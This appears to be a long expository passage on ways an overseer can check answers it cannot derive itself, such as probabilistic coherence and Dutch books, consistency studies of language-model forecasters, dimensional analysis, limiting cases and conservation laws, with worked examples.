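Most monotonicity invariants assume that everything else stays the same. Adding a road can't lengthen the shortest route, but it can lengthen everyone's journey time. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute per 100 drivers. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

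Now someone builds a very fast link between the two midpoints, so drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Everyone does, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes with all 4,000 drivers on it. But each journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching back alone. This is Braess's paradox. An overseer who expected the new road to shorten journeys would reject a correct answer.

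A factor missing from the data can also reverse the direction. Suppose low-income borrowers default on 10% of their small loans and 20% of their large ones, while high-income borrowers default on 2% and 4%. Larger loans are riskier in both groups. But if low-income borrowers take 80% of the small loans and only 10% of the large ones, 8.4% of small loans end in default and 5.6% of large ones. A model with no data on income should then predict a lower risk for a larger loan, and constraining its predicted risk to rise with loan size would make it less accurate.

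Fluri and colleagues considered this problem when they chose to ask about bail rather than reoffending. They thought that granting bail because of a worse record would be unfair and illogical, whatever the facts. How another crime affects the chance of reoffending is an empirical question, and they allowed that the chance might fall beyond some number of crimes, though they thought this unlikely.

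The direction can also depend on exactly which quantity you forecast. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) points out that the number of borrowers who have ever defaulted can never fall, while the number currently behind on payments can fall as people catch up. The rule for cumulative defaults applies only to forecasts based on the same information. If a lender estimates total defaults by 2030 and by 2032 today, the 2030 estimate can't exceed the 2032 one, but next year the lender may revise either one up or down.

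## Probabilistic coherence: forecasts that must fit one another

Forecasts based on the same information have to agree on more than their order. A lender who puts a borrower's chance of defaulting this year at 3% must put the chance of no default at exactly 97%. Rules like this are hard invariants, because they follow from the definition of probability and hold for any subject. Write P(A) for the chance of an event A and P(B | A) for the chance of B if A happens. The main rules are:

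- Complement: P(A) + P(not A) = 1. More generally, if exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their chances add to one.
- Nesting: if A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The World Cup inequality is an example.
- Conjunction bounds: P(A and B) is no more than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If the chance of rain is 70% on Saturday and 60% on Sunday, the chance of rain on both days is between 30% and 60%.
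- Conditional probability: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If a politician has a 40% chance of nomination, and a 50% chance of winning the election if nominated, the chance of both is 20%.
- Total probability: P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

Bayes' rule comes from writing P(A and B) in two ways, which gives P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

The overseer needs to know only how the events are related, but mistakes about that cause false alarms. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe a benchmark built from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. One of their example questions is which team will win a basketball championship. Only one team can win, so the chances for all the teams add to one. Another is which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025. He can meet several, so those chances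 can add to far more than one, and an overseer who expected a total of one would reject correct forecasts.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti replaced the list of rules with a single test. In this test, a forecaster must accept bets at its own stated probabilities, and an opponent may take either side of any bet. A bet that pays $1 if an event occurs costs the event's stated probability in dollars. A Dutch book is a set of bets that earns the opponent a profit whatever happens.

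The theorem states that forecasts are coherent, meaning that they agree with at least one possible probability distribution, exactly when no Dutch book exists.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
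| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add to only 0.7833. The opponent buys a $1 bet on each narrow range for a total of 78.33 cents and sells a $1 bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, the opponent collects $1 on one of the narrow bets and pays $1 on the wide one. If it lands outside, no bet pays. Either way, the opponent keeps 3.34 cents, which is about 1.1 cents per dollar of the $3 total stake.

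One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If the forecasts agree with some probability distribution, then under that distribution every bet has an expected profit of zero, and so does every set of bets. A set of bets that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such set exists.

The other direction uses linear programming, as in the bakery problem. Let the events be E₁, …, Eₙ and the forecasts p₁, …, pₙ. Divide the future into m outcomes, each detailed enough to settle every event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. A stake of bᵢ on event i earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The largest profit the opponent can guarantee per unit staked is

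L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The dual of this problem, which has the same value, is to find the smallest ε such that moving each forecast by at most ε can make them all coherent. In the stock example, raising each of the two narrow forecasts by about 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them coherent. If L is zero, no forecast has to move, so they are already coherent.

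The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one forecast must differ from its true probability by L or more. For two forecasts, this is the earlier rule that one of them is wrong by at least half the discrepancy.

As before, the overseer can check the result without trusting the solver. If the forecasts are incoherent, the solver can supply the bets, and the overseer can add up the profit in each outcome. If they are coherent, the solver can supply a probability for each outcome, and the overseer can check that these add up to the forecasts.

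Checking coherence is difficult because the number of possible outcomes can double with each new event. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have about a billion possible combinations, so in practice researchers test small groups of closely related events.

### What a complete test can and cannot establish

A forecaster can pass many separate checks and still be incoherent. Suppose they give each of three events a 50% chance and say that no two can happen together. Each pair satisfies the conjunction bounds, because the lower bound on the chance of both events happening is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But the chances of all three add up to 150%, and the total for mutually exclusive events cannot exceed 100%. An overseer who checked only pairs would miss this, while the linear program finds a guaranteed profit of 0.083 per unit staked.

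De Finetti's condition is both necessary and sufficient for coherence. Forecasts that satisfy it agree with some probability distribution, so, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues, no further test of the same answers can reject them as irrational. An overseer who checks only some coherence rules may miss a violation of another, but if L = 0, coherence can reveal nothing more about those answers.

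Asking for more forecasts can reveal incoherence that the earlier ones did not. Adding an event to the set can raise L but never lower it, because the opponent keeps all the old bets and gains a new one. For example, someone who has given coherent chances of rain for Saturday and for Sunday might then give a chance of rain on both days that is inconsistent with them.

However, the test doesn't rank one coherent forecaster above another. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is badly wrong, but no opponent can make a guaranteed profit, because the forecasts would all be correct if every stock did rise by 150%.

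A pass is still strong evidence against random guessing. A person who picks two whole percentages at random for an event and its complement has a 1 in 101 chance of satisfying the complement rule, so a pass provides 6.7 bits of evidence.

### What a violation is worth

A violation also shows how to reduce the mean squared error without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its complement a 60% chance each. If the event occurs, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and the mean is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. If it doesn't occur, the errors swap and the mean is the same. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces the mean to 0.25 in either case.

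A graph shows why, with the first forecast on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the old forecasts to either outcome equals the squared distance from the old forecasts to the new ones plus the squared distance from the new forecasts to that outcome. Here that is 0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50, and dividing by two gives the means above.

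With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are the possible outcomes. Projection moves an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of this solid. At that point, the lines to the original forecast and to any outcome form a right angle or wider, so the total squared error falls by at least the squared distance moved, whichever outcome occurs. For at least one outcome it falls by exactly that amount, so projection can't guarantee a larger improvement.

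The guarantee applies only to the nearest coherent forecasts. Changing forecasts of 60% and 60% to 90% and 10% also makes them coherent, but if the event doesn't occur, the mean squared error rises from 0.26 to 0.81.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure violations by a similar guarantee, with a logarithmic score in place of squared error. The score for each question is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Their arbitrage measure is the largest total improvement in this score that someone could guarantee by changing the forecasts. For an event and its complement with forecasts p and q, it is

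V = −2 log[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ].

The measure is 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its complement. It is 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a total of one by the same 0.1. The second value is larger because a forecast of 0.89 implies an 11% chance for the complement, eleven times the stated 1%. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used a separate score for each rule, and most of those scores would treat these two pairs alike. Because the measure uses the same unit for every rule, an overseer can also add up violations of different rules.

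The measure extends to conditional forecasts. If the condition doesn't occur, nobody can say whether the forecast was right, so it scores zero and any bet on it is void.

### Which rules track accuracy

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke simple consistency rules such as negation. Paleka and colleagues later asked whether such failures could be used to tell which forecasters are more accurate. They built forecasters from eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without a prompt to reason first. They took questions from prediction platforms and news articles, and used a language model to combine them into groups whose probabilities had to obey one of ten rules. The answers to all the original questions were known by the time of the analysis, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's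 violations with its Brier score.

The table gives the correlations, using the arbitrage measure. A positive number means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
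| Bounds on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Bounds on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability rules were most strongly linked to accuracy on both sets. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the complement rule more were somewhat more accurate.

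Trivial answers can satisfy some of the rules, which may explain part of the difference between the rules. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten, failing only the two conditional-probability rules and the rule that splits "A or B" into two separate parts. The conditional rule, for example, would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. These three rules had the highest correlations on the news questions. Answering 0% to everything satisfies the conditional rule but breaks the complement rule. Together, these two rules exclude every constant answer.

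Paleka and colleagues list fifteen forecasters but left out any that did worse than answering 50% every time, so the correlations come from at most fourteen. With fourteen forecasters, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation beyond ±0.53 about one time in twenty, and forecasters that share a model are not fully independent. For some rules, the result also depends on how the researchers measured violations. The correlation for the total-probability rule on platform questions was 0.20 with the arbitrage measure but 0.77 with an alternative based on statistical noise.

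Better models may also be more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues therefore compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, so it adds little to what an overseer could learn from an ordinary exam. Consistency on the conditional-probability rule correlated much more strongly than either.

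Violations were common at the time. Paleka and colleagues counted a failure when the arbitrage measure reached 0.01, which is about what a forecaster would get by giving an event 50% and its complement 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the complement rule on 58% of the platform questions and 52% of the news questions.

### Tests of newer models

Andrews and Sarkar applied de Finetti's full test to fifteen more recent models in 2026. Each of their 100 cases was a stock on a particular day between August and December 2025. A model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next return would fall in each of four ranges, and in every combination of two or three of them. Each of these fourteen questions went to a separate session, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

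The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Since the profit is a lower limit on the largest error, at least one of Mistral's fourteen forecasts was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more in an average case. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

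Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by coherence and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in coherence, and only 32 had one in accuracy. An overseer choosing between forecasters could therefore use coherence to rank them fairly reliably without waiting for any outcomes, at least on questions like these.

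The correlation is probably higher than it would be for accuracy on other questions, because the same fourteen forecasts determine both numbers and incoherent forecasts contain some avoidable squared error. By the projection argument, Mistral's incoherence alone accounts for at least 0.003 of its Brier score. Several models had also finished training after the days being forecast and might have remembered some returns. A model that remembered them would be both accurate and coherent.

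Events with more logical connections produced larger violations. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about the pair raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can only raise this profit, so they also compared sets of the same size, each with four questions about one stock and four about the pair. In the "linked" sets, the four questions about the pair split a single event into all the ways it could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, these questions were spread over different events. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002.

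This is useful for designing tests, but it doesn't show that the models reason worse about connected events. A linked set must satisfy one more equation, so the same errors in the individual forecasts would produce more violations.

The way the overseer asks also matters. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it was given all fourteen questions at once. An overseer who wants to detect errors should therefore ask the questions separately, because a system that gets them together can make its answers fit one another without forecasting the stock any more accurately. Incoherence rose when the prompt included the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and rose more when the user said that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. The largest increase was about tenfold.

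Randomness in the model explains little of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time, and averaging the answers reduced the incoherence only modestly.

They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the test measured average guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, over three times the figure for next-day forecasts.

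Models that can search the web have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions. They generated related questions for each one and checked 50 groups of each kind by hand, finding no errors in the logical relationships. The forecasts for an event and its complement should sum to one, but the root-mean-square deviation was about 0.22.

### Why coherent forecasts are not always better

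If projection is guaranteed to reduce the total error, making forecasts coherent might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program generated a related question, asked the model both, adjusted the two forecasts to be coherent, and kept the adjusted forecast for the original question. The program repeated this process up to four levels deep, adjusting the related forecasts in the same way before using them. For the total-probability rule, the program applied the correction up to four times in a row, with new related questions each time.

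| Rule enforced | Brier score before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.185 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| Complement and paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.185 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the complement rule cut its average violation from 0.036 to 0.004 but made the forecasts less accurate. It also raised the average violation of the conditional-probability rule from 0.062 to 0.131. The paraphrase and total-probability rules brought small gains in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method didn't reliably improve forecasts. They couldn't afford to try all ten rules together, which would have taken 49 model calls per question at one level and cost about $2,500 per question at four levels.

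The guarantee covers the total error on all the forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question, so their results don't contradict it. In the earlier example, changing both forecasts from 60% to 50% reduces the total error whatever happens. But if the event occurs, the squared error on the event rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error on the complement falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who had asked only about the event would have been better off with the original forecast.

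Whether making the forecasts coherent improves the forecast on the original question, on average, depends on how accurate the related forecasts are. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. A coherent forecaster would have the same score on both, so the model was evidently worse at forecasting the negations.

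Their figures make it possible to calculate what projection would do if it used only the complement. The new forecast is the average of the original and the one that the complement implies. Its Brier score is the average of the two old scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts:

(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 ≈ 0.1524.

The average score over both questions falls from 0.164 to 0.152, a 7% improvement. But all of the improvement comes from the complement, and the score on the original question gets very slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1524.

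Yuan and colleagues applied their own projection to groups of about seven questions, including nested events and sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. This removed every violation and improved the score on the original question by the 2.8% mentioned in the section on monotonicity. When prompted to make the forecasts consistent, GPT-5.1 produced forecasts that scored 4.0% worse. The guarantee didn't cover these because the model could choose coherent forecasts far from the originals.

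The smaller model that revised the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning, called the reconciler below, also improved the score on the complements by 20%, which left them nearly as accurate as the original questions. Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full reconciler | −9.3% | −83% |
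| No reward for consistency in training | −9.7% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |

The reward for consistency and the related questions both made the forecasts much more consistent, but neither made a statistically clear difference to accuracy. Access to the reasoning did make a clear difference to accuracy. Averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts of the same question, without a reconciler, improved the Brier score by 6.6%, and the remaining gap to the full reconciler could be due to chance.

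## Dimensional analysis and limiting cases: checking a formula nobody could derive

Coherence checks need several forecasts to compare. An overseer with only one formula, which they could not have derived, can compare it with what people already know about the quantities in it. Even with little knowledge of the field, they can check whether the formula gives the right kind of quantity and whether it gives the right answer in extreme cases where the answer is obvious.

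### Why both sides must match

The dimension of a quantity is the kind of thing it measures, regardless of its units. Metres and miles, for example, are both units of length. A speed has the dimension length/time, an acceleration length/time², and an energy mass × length²/time².

Both sides of a physical equation must have the same dimension, because otherwise its truth would depend on the choice of units. For example, when a falling stone reaches 20 metres per second, it has fallen about 20 metres, so the equation "distance equals speed" roughly holds in metres and seconds, but it fails when the same speed is written as 1,200 metres per minute. For the same reason, a formula can only add or subtract quantities of the same dimension, and can only take the exponential, logarithm or sine of a pure number.

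*Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) treats dimensional consistency as an exact symmetry under changes of units. An overseer can therefore also test a system that gives numbers without a formula, by asking the same question in metres and in feet and checking that the answers agree after conversion.

### The Pi theorem and the first atomic bomb

By the Buckingham Pi theorem, a relation among n quantities with k independent dimensions can be rewritten in terms of n − k dimensionless groups. Each group is a product of powers of the original quantities in which all the dimensions cancel. For instance, three speeds involve length and time but always in the same combination, so k is 1 and there are two groups, such as the ratios of the second and third speeds to the first.

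The best-known application is to the blast wave of an atomic bomb, which the British physicist G. I. Taylor studied in 1941. Suppose the radius of the fireball depends only on the energy released, the density of the surrounding air and the time since the explosion.

| Quantity | Dimension |
|---|---|
| Energy E | mass × length²/time² |
| Air density ρ | mass/length³ |
| Time t | time |
| Radius R | length |

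With four quantities and three dimensions, there is one group. To find it:

1. Divide E by ρ to cancel the mass, which leaves length⁵/time².
2. Multiply by t² to cancel the time, which leaves length⁵.
3. Divide by R⁵, which leaves the pure number Et²/(ρR⁵).

This group has nothing left to depend on, so it must equal some constant K. Therefore

E = KρR⁵/t²  and  R = (Et²/(Kρ))^(1/5).

An overseer who knows no fluid dynamics can reject any formula for E that combines these quantities differently. A system that guessed the powers of ρ, R and t at random from the whole numbers from −5 to 5 would have a 1 in 1,331 chance of finding the right combination. Passing the check therefore gives 10.4 bits of evidence against such guessing, but no evidence about K.

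The formula also gives an estimate of the energy. Taylor (1950), in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*, used declassified photographs of the 1945 Trinity test in New Mexico. In one of them, the fireball had a radius of 130 metres after 0.025 seconds. Taking the density of air as 1.25 kg/m³ and K as 1,

E ≈ 1.25 × 130⁵ / 0.025² ≈ 7.4 × 10¹³ joules,

or about 17,500 tons of TNT. Taylor fitted a line to the whole series of photographs and used K = 0.856, which gave 16,800 tons. President Truman had announced 20,000 tons, and the usual figure today is about 25,000. Taylor's estimate leaves out the energy that radiated beyond the fireball.

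Taylor calculated K from the equations of fluid flow. Popular accounts often say that he got his answer from dimensional analysis and found K from tests with ordinary explosives, which Deakin (2011) corrects in *The First Atomic Test*. K depends on γ, a pure number that describes how the pressure of air responds to compression, and Taylor was unsure which value to use in such a hot fireball. The values he tried, from 1.2 to 1.667, gave estimates from 34,000 down to 9,500 tons, and dimensional analysis can't be used to determine which is right.

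### When the list of quantities is incomplete

The requirement that both sides of a formula have the same dimensions is a hard invariant. The form of the blast formula is less certain because it also depends on including every relevant quantity. In Taylor's earliest photograph, taken after 0.0001 seconds, the radius was 11.1 metres, which gives a value of R⁵/t² only a quarter of the one he fitted to the series. The fireball was still too small for the explosion to be treated as starting from a single point.

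Villar and colleagues give a more famous example. Around 1900, physicists wanted a formula for the intensity of the light that a hot, perfectly black object gives off at each wavelength. If the intensity depends only on the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k_B, which relates temperature to energy, it must equal a constant times

ck_BT/λ⁴.

With a constant of 2, this is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which fits measurements at long wavelengths but fails badly at short ones. The list lacked Planck's constant, h, which nobody had yet identified. Including h adds a second dimensionless group, hc/(λk_BT), on which the correct law depends. An overseer who trusted the list without h would have rejected Planck's correct formula, even though its units are consistent.

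### What units can't detect

The time a pendulum takes to swing out and back, its period, could depend on its length L, the acceleration due to gravity g, the mass of the weight and the angle θ from which someone releases it. Only the mass contains the dimension of mass, so nothing could cancel it and it can't appear in the formula. The only combination of L and g with the dimension of time is √(L/g), so

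period = F(θ) × √(L/g).

A pendulum's period is √(L/g) times F, a function of the angle from which it swings. A formula with √(g/L) is wrong because that has the dimension 1/time. But the angle is a pure number, so the units don't restrict F. For small swings F is 2π, and it grows with the angle, reaching a value 18% larger at 90 degrees. A formula whose F is missing a factor of 2, has a minus sign in the wrong place or shrinks with the angle still has the right units.

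A dimensional check also cannot distinguish between different quantities with the same dimensions. Torque and energy both have dimensions of mass × length²/time², so a system that calculates one when asked for the other will pass.

A unit check excludes the most formulas when the problem has many independent dimensions and few quantities, because fewer dimensionless groups remain. For a weight swinging on a spring, Villar and colleagues counted 187,500 products of powers of the relevant quantities, within limits on the size of the powers. Only 286 of these, or about one in 656, were dimensionless.

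Dimensional analysis catches fewer errors when physicists choose units that remove dimensions. Particle physicists often set the speed of light to 1, which turns every speed v into a pure number. Both mv and mv² then pass the check as formulas for energy.

Dimensional analysis can't detect errors when every quantity is a pure number, which rules it out for most of mathematics. However, an overseer can sometimes assign dimensions where the problem has none. For example, in the integral of 1/(x² + a²) over all x, with a positive, the overseer can treat x and a as lengths. The integral then adds up terms with the dimension length/length², so the answer must be a number divided by a. This excludes πa, but it allows 2/a as well as the correct answer, π/a.

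### Limiting cases and special values

Limiting cases can test the dimensionless part of a formula, which checking units cannot. The overseer sets a parameter to zero, infinity or some special value where the answer is known, and checks whether the formula gives that answer.

For example, two weights hang from a rope over a light, frictionless pulley. The heavier one, m₁, accelerates downwards at

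g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

Suppose a system loses the minus sign and writes m₁ + m₂ in the numerator too. The units are still right, but two equal weights should balance, and the faulty formula gives them an acceleration of g, as if in free fall.

A formula for a pendulum's period can be checked at two limits. For very small swings, anyone with a watch can find that a one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. A weight on a rigid rod that starts exactly upside down is balanced and never falls, so the period must grow without bound as the starting angle θ approaches 180 degrees. The table applies both checks to formulas that a system might propose for all swings below 180 degrees, with θ in radians where it appears as θ².

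| Proposed period | Error | Units | Limiting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(g/L) | Fraction upside down | Reject | Not needed |
| π√(L/g) | Missing factor of 2 | Pass | Reject: one second for small swings |
| 2π√(L/g) × (1 − θ²/16) | Wrong sign | Pass | Reject: the period shrinks as θ grows |
| 2π√(L/g) / cos(θ/2) | Wrong dependence on angle | Pass | Pass both |

The last formula passes both limiting-case checks but is wrong. It is right for small swings, and the period it gives grows without limit near 180 degrees, as it should. At 90 degrees, however, it makes the period 41% longer than for small swings, when the correct figure is 18%. Checking a limiting case can't detect an error that disappears in that limit, so these two checks don't test the angles in between.

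Limits can also cause false alarms if the overseer applies them outside a formula's intended range. The textbook formula 2π√(L/g) stays finite at 180 degrees, but it is only meant for small swings. With Taylor's figures, the blast formula predicts a shock wave slower than sound after about half a second, which is impossible. This shows that some other quantity, here the pressure of the surrounding air, must matter later, but it doesn't refute the formula for the first 0.06 seconds, which the photographs cover.

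The short-wavelength limit exposed an error in the Rayleigh–Jeans law. As the wavelength approaches zero, the predicted intensity grows so fast that any warm object would give off infinite energy. Planck's formula avoids this and approaches the Rayleigh–Jeans law at long wavelengths, where that law is accurate. Physicists have since used limits similarly to check a particle-physics formula that an AI system found.

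### Programs that search for formulas with units

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, built a program that starts with dimensional analysis. Each variable's dimension is a list of powers, so the program can find the dimensionless groups by solving linear equations. It then looks for a formula that uses those groups. For the gravitational force between two objects, this step reduces nine input variables to six.

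Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and it found all of them. For about a quarter, the units determined everything but a constant, which the program found from the data. Without the dimensional step, it still found 93, because it could discover many of the same simplifications by fitting a neural network to the data. The seven it missed included Planck's radiation law, even though Planck's constant was among its inputs. Udrescu and Tegmark concluded that using units often saves a lot of time but is usually not essential. But their program had plentiful, clean data, and an overseer who has only a single formula can't use data in place of units.

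They also suggest using special values to guide the search. If a formula is known to be right when some variable is zero, the program need only try extra terms that vanish there. A limit check at zero would miss errors in these terms.

Villar and colleagues built units into the learning method. Their models receive only dimensionless groups of the original inputs, predict a dimensionless answer, and multiply it by a combination of the original inputs that has the required dimension. The researchers compared a network of this kind with an ordinary one that had the same number of parameters and the same training. Both predicted the motion of two weights joined by springs, and the table gives their average relative errors.

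| Test data | Ordinary model | Model with units built in |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as in training | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Every quantity involving mass scaled up 3 to 7 times | 0.367 | 0.009 |
| Masses, springs and lengths from a wider range | 0.189 | 0.044 |

The second row is the least surprising, because scaling every mass in this way is equivalent to changing the unit of mass. The third row is better evidence that units help a model handle new situations. But when a model has units built in, passing a unit check is no evidence that its answer is right, as with any built-in symmetry.

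### Unit errors in language models' physics

Software can check units. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a verifier that checks them at each step of a language model's solution and treats a joule as equivalent to a kg·m²/s². The paper acknowledges that a solution can pass and still be scientifically wrong. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) uses language models as the checkers, with one prompt for unit conversions and another for edge cases and extreme values.

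Someone still has to tell the software what each symbol measures, and language models can get this wrong. *AI Buckingham* (2026), which describes a system that searches for dimensionless laws, tested three small OpenAI models on assigning dimensions. A check followed by one chance to revise raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. But in one problem where all the original assignments were correct, six trials failed because of the checker's own corrections and the records it cited.

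The shrinking gains suggest that unit errors are among the first to disappear as models improve. Other error counts are consistent with this. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted models' mistakes on condensed-matter physics into eight categories, and unit errors made up less than 2%. Misused concepts and models made up 52% of the errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67% for GPT-4o. In *PRL-Bench* (2026), which tests research-level physics, wrong formulas or concepts accounted for 47% of GPT-5.4's errors.

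These figures don't measure how many wrong derivations a unit check would catch. A model that uses the wrong law may also get the wrong units, and an algebra mistake that loses a square changes the units, but one that loses a factor of 2 doesn't. Error categories also differ, and *PhysElite* (2026) counts errors in unit conversion as numerical mistakes. To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to run the check on a collection of wrong derivations. If the check raised no false alarms, a pass would provide 0.03 bits of evidence that a derivation is correct at a catch rate of 2%, and only half a bit at 30%.

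Some of the remaining errors are clearly ones that a check of units would miss. *Physics* (2025) describes a problem in which Qwen3.5-9B invented electric currents in a magnet and got a magnetic field with the wrong sign. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7% on a test of quantum field theory, and that when strong models did fail, they sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the answer to the actual question. Such a result will often have the right units, so to catch it the overseer needs a limiting case in which the textbook problem and the actual one have different answers.

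## Conservation laws and other equations the answer must satisfy

A formula can have the right units and still predict that energy appears from nowhere. An overseer can catch this with a conservation law, which concerns a quantity that anyone can calculate from the answer, such as total mass, momentum or energy. In a closed system the quantity must stay constant. In an open one it can change only by what enters minus what leaves. The residual is the amount by which an answer misses this balance:

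residual = (amount at the end − amount at the start) − (amount that entered − amount that left).

Suppose a 1 kg cart rolls at 6 m/s along a frictionless track and hits a stationary 2 kg cart. Springy bumpers make the collision perfectly elastic, so none of the carts' kinetic energy turns into heat. Before the collision, the total momentum (mass times velocity) is 6 kg·m/s and the total kinetic energy (½mv²) is 18 joules. The table shows how five proposed outcomes compare with these totals. Negative velocities mean backward motion.

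| Light cart (m/s) | Heavy cart (m/s) | Momentum residual | Energy residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| −4 | 5 | 0 | +15 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are wrong, though two of them would have passed a check of momentum alone. The last two satisfy both laws, but only the fifth is correct, because in the fourth the carts have passed through each other.

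Counting unknowns and equations shows how much the laws leave undetermined. Infinitely many pairs of values for the two unknown velocities satisfy the momentum equation, but only two of those pairs also satisfy the energy equation. Together with the fact that solid carts can't pass through each other, the two laws are a characterising set.

Conservation laws usually don't determine the whole answer. When two billiard balls collide on a table, their final velocities have two unknown components each, but there are only three equations for these four unknowns, two for momentum and one for energy. Many outcomes satisfy all three, and the right one depends on where the balls touch. A global weather forecast can contain millions of unknowns, while the laws for total air, water and energy give only three equations.

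An answer with unrelated errors will almost never satisfy an exact equation, so a zero residual is strong evidence against errors of that kind. But an error that only moves something from one place to another leaves the total unchanged. For example, a weather forecast can put a storm over the wrong country and still have the right total mass of air.

### When the residual should be zero

The third outcome in the table would be correct if the carts had soft bumpers that turned 9 joules of kinetic energy into heat. Total energy would still be constant. An overseer who doesn't know how soft the bumpers are can conclude only that the final kinetic energy is at most 18 joules. So the overseer has to check that the law applies before treating a residual as proof of an error.

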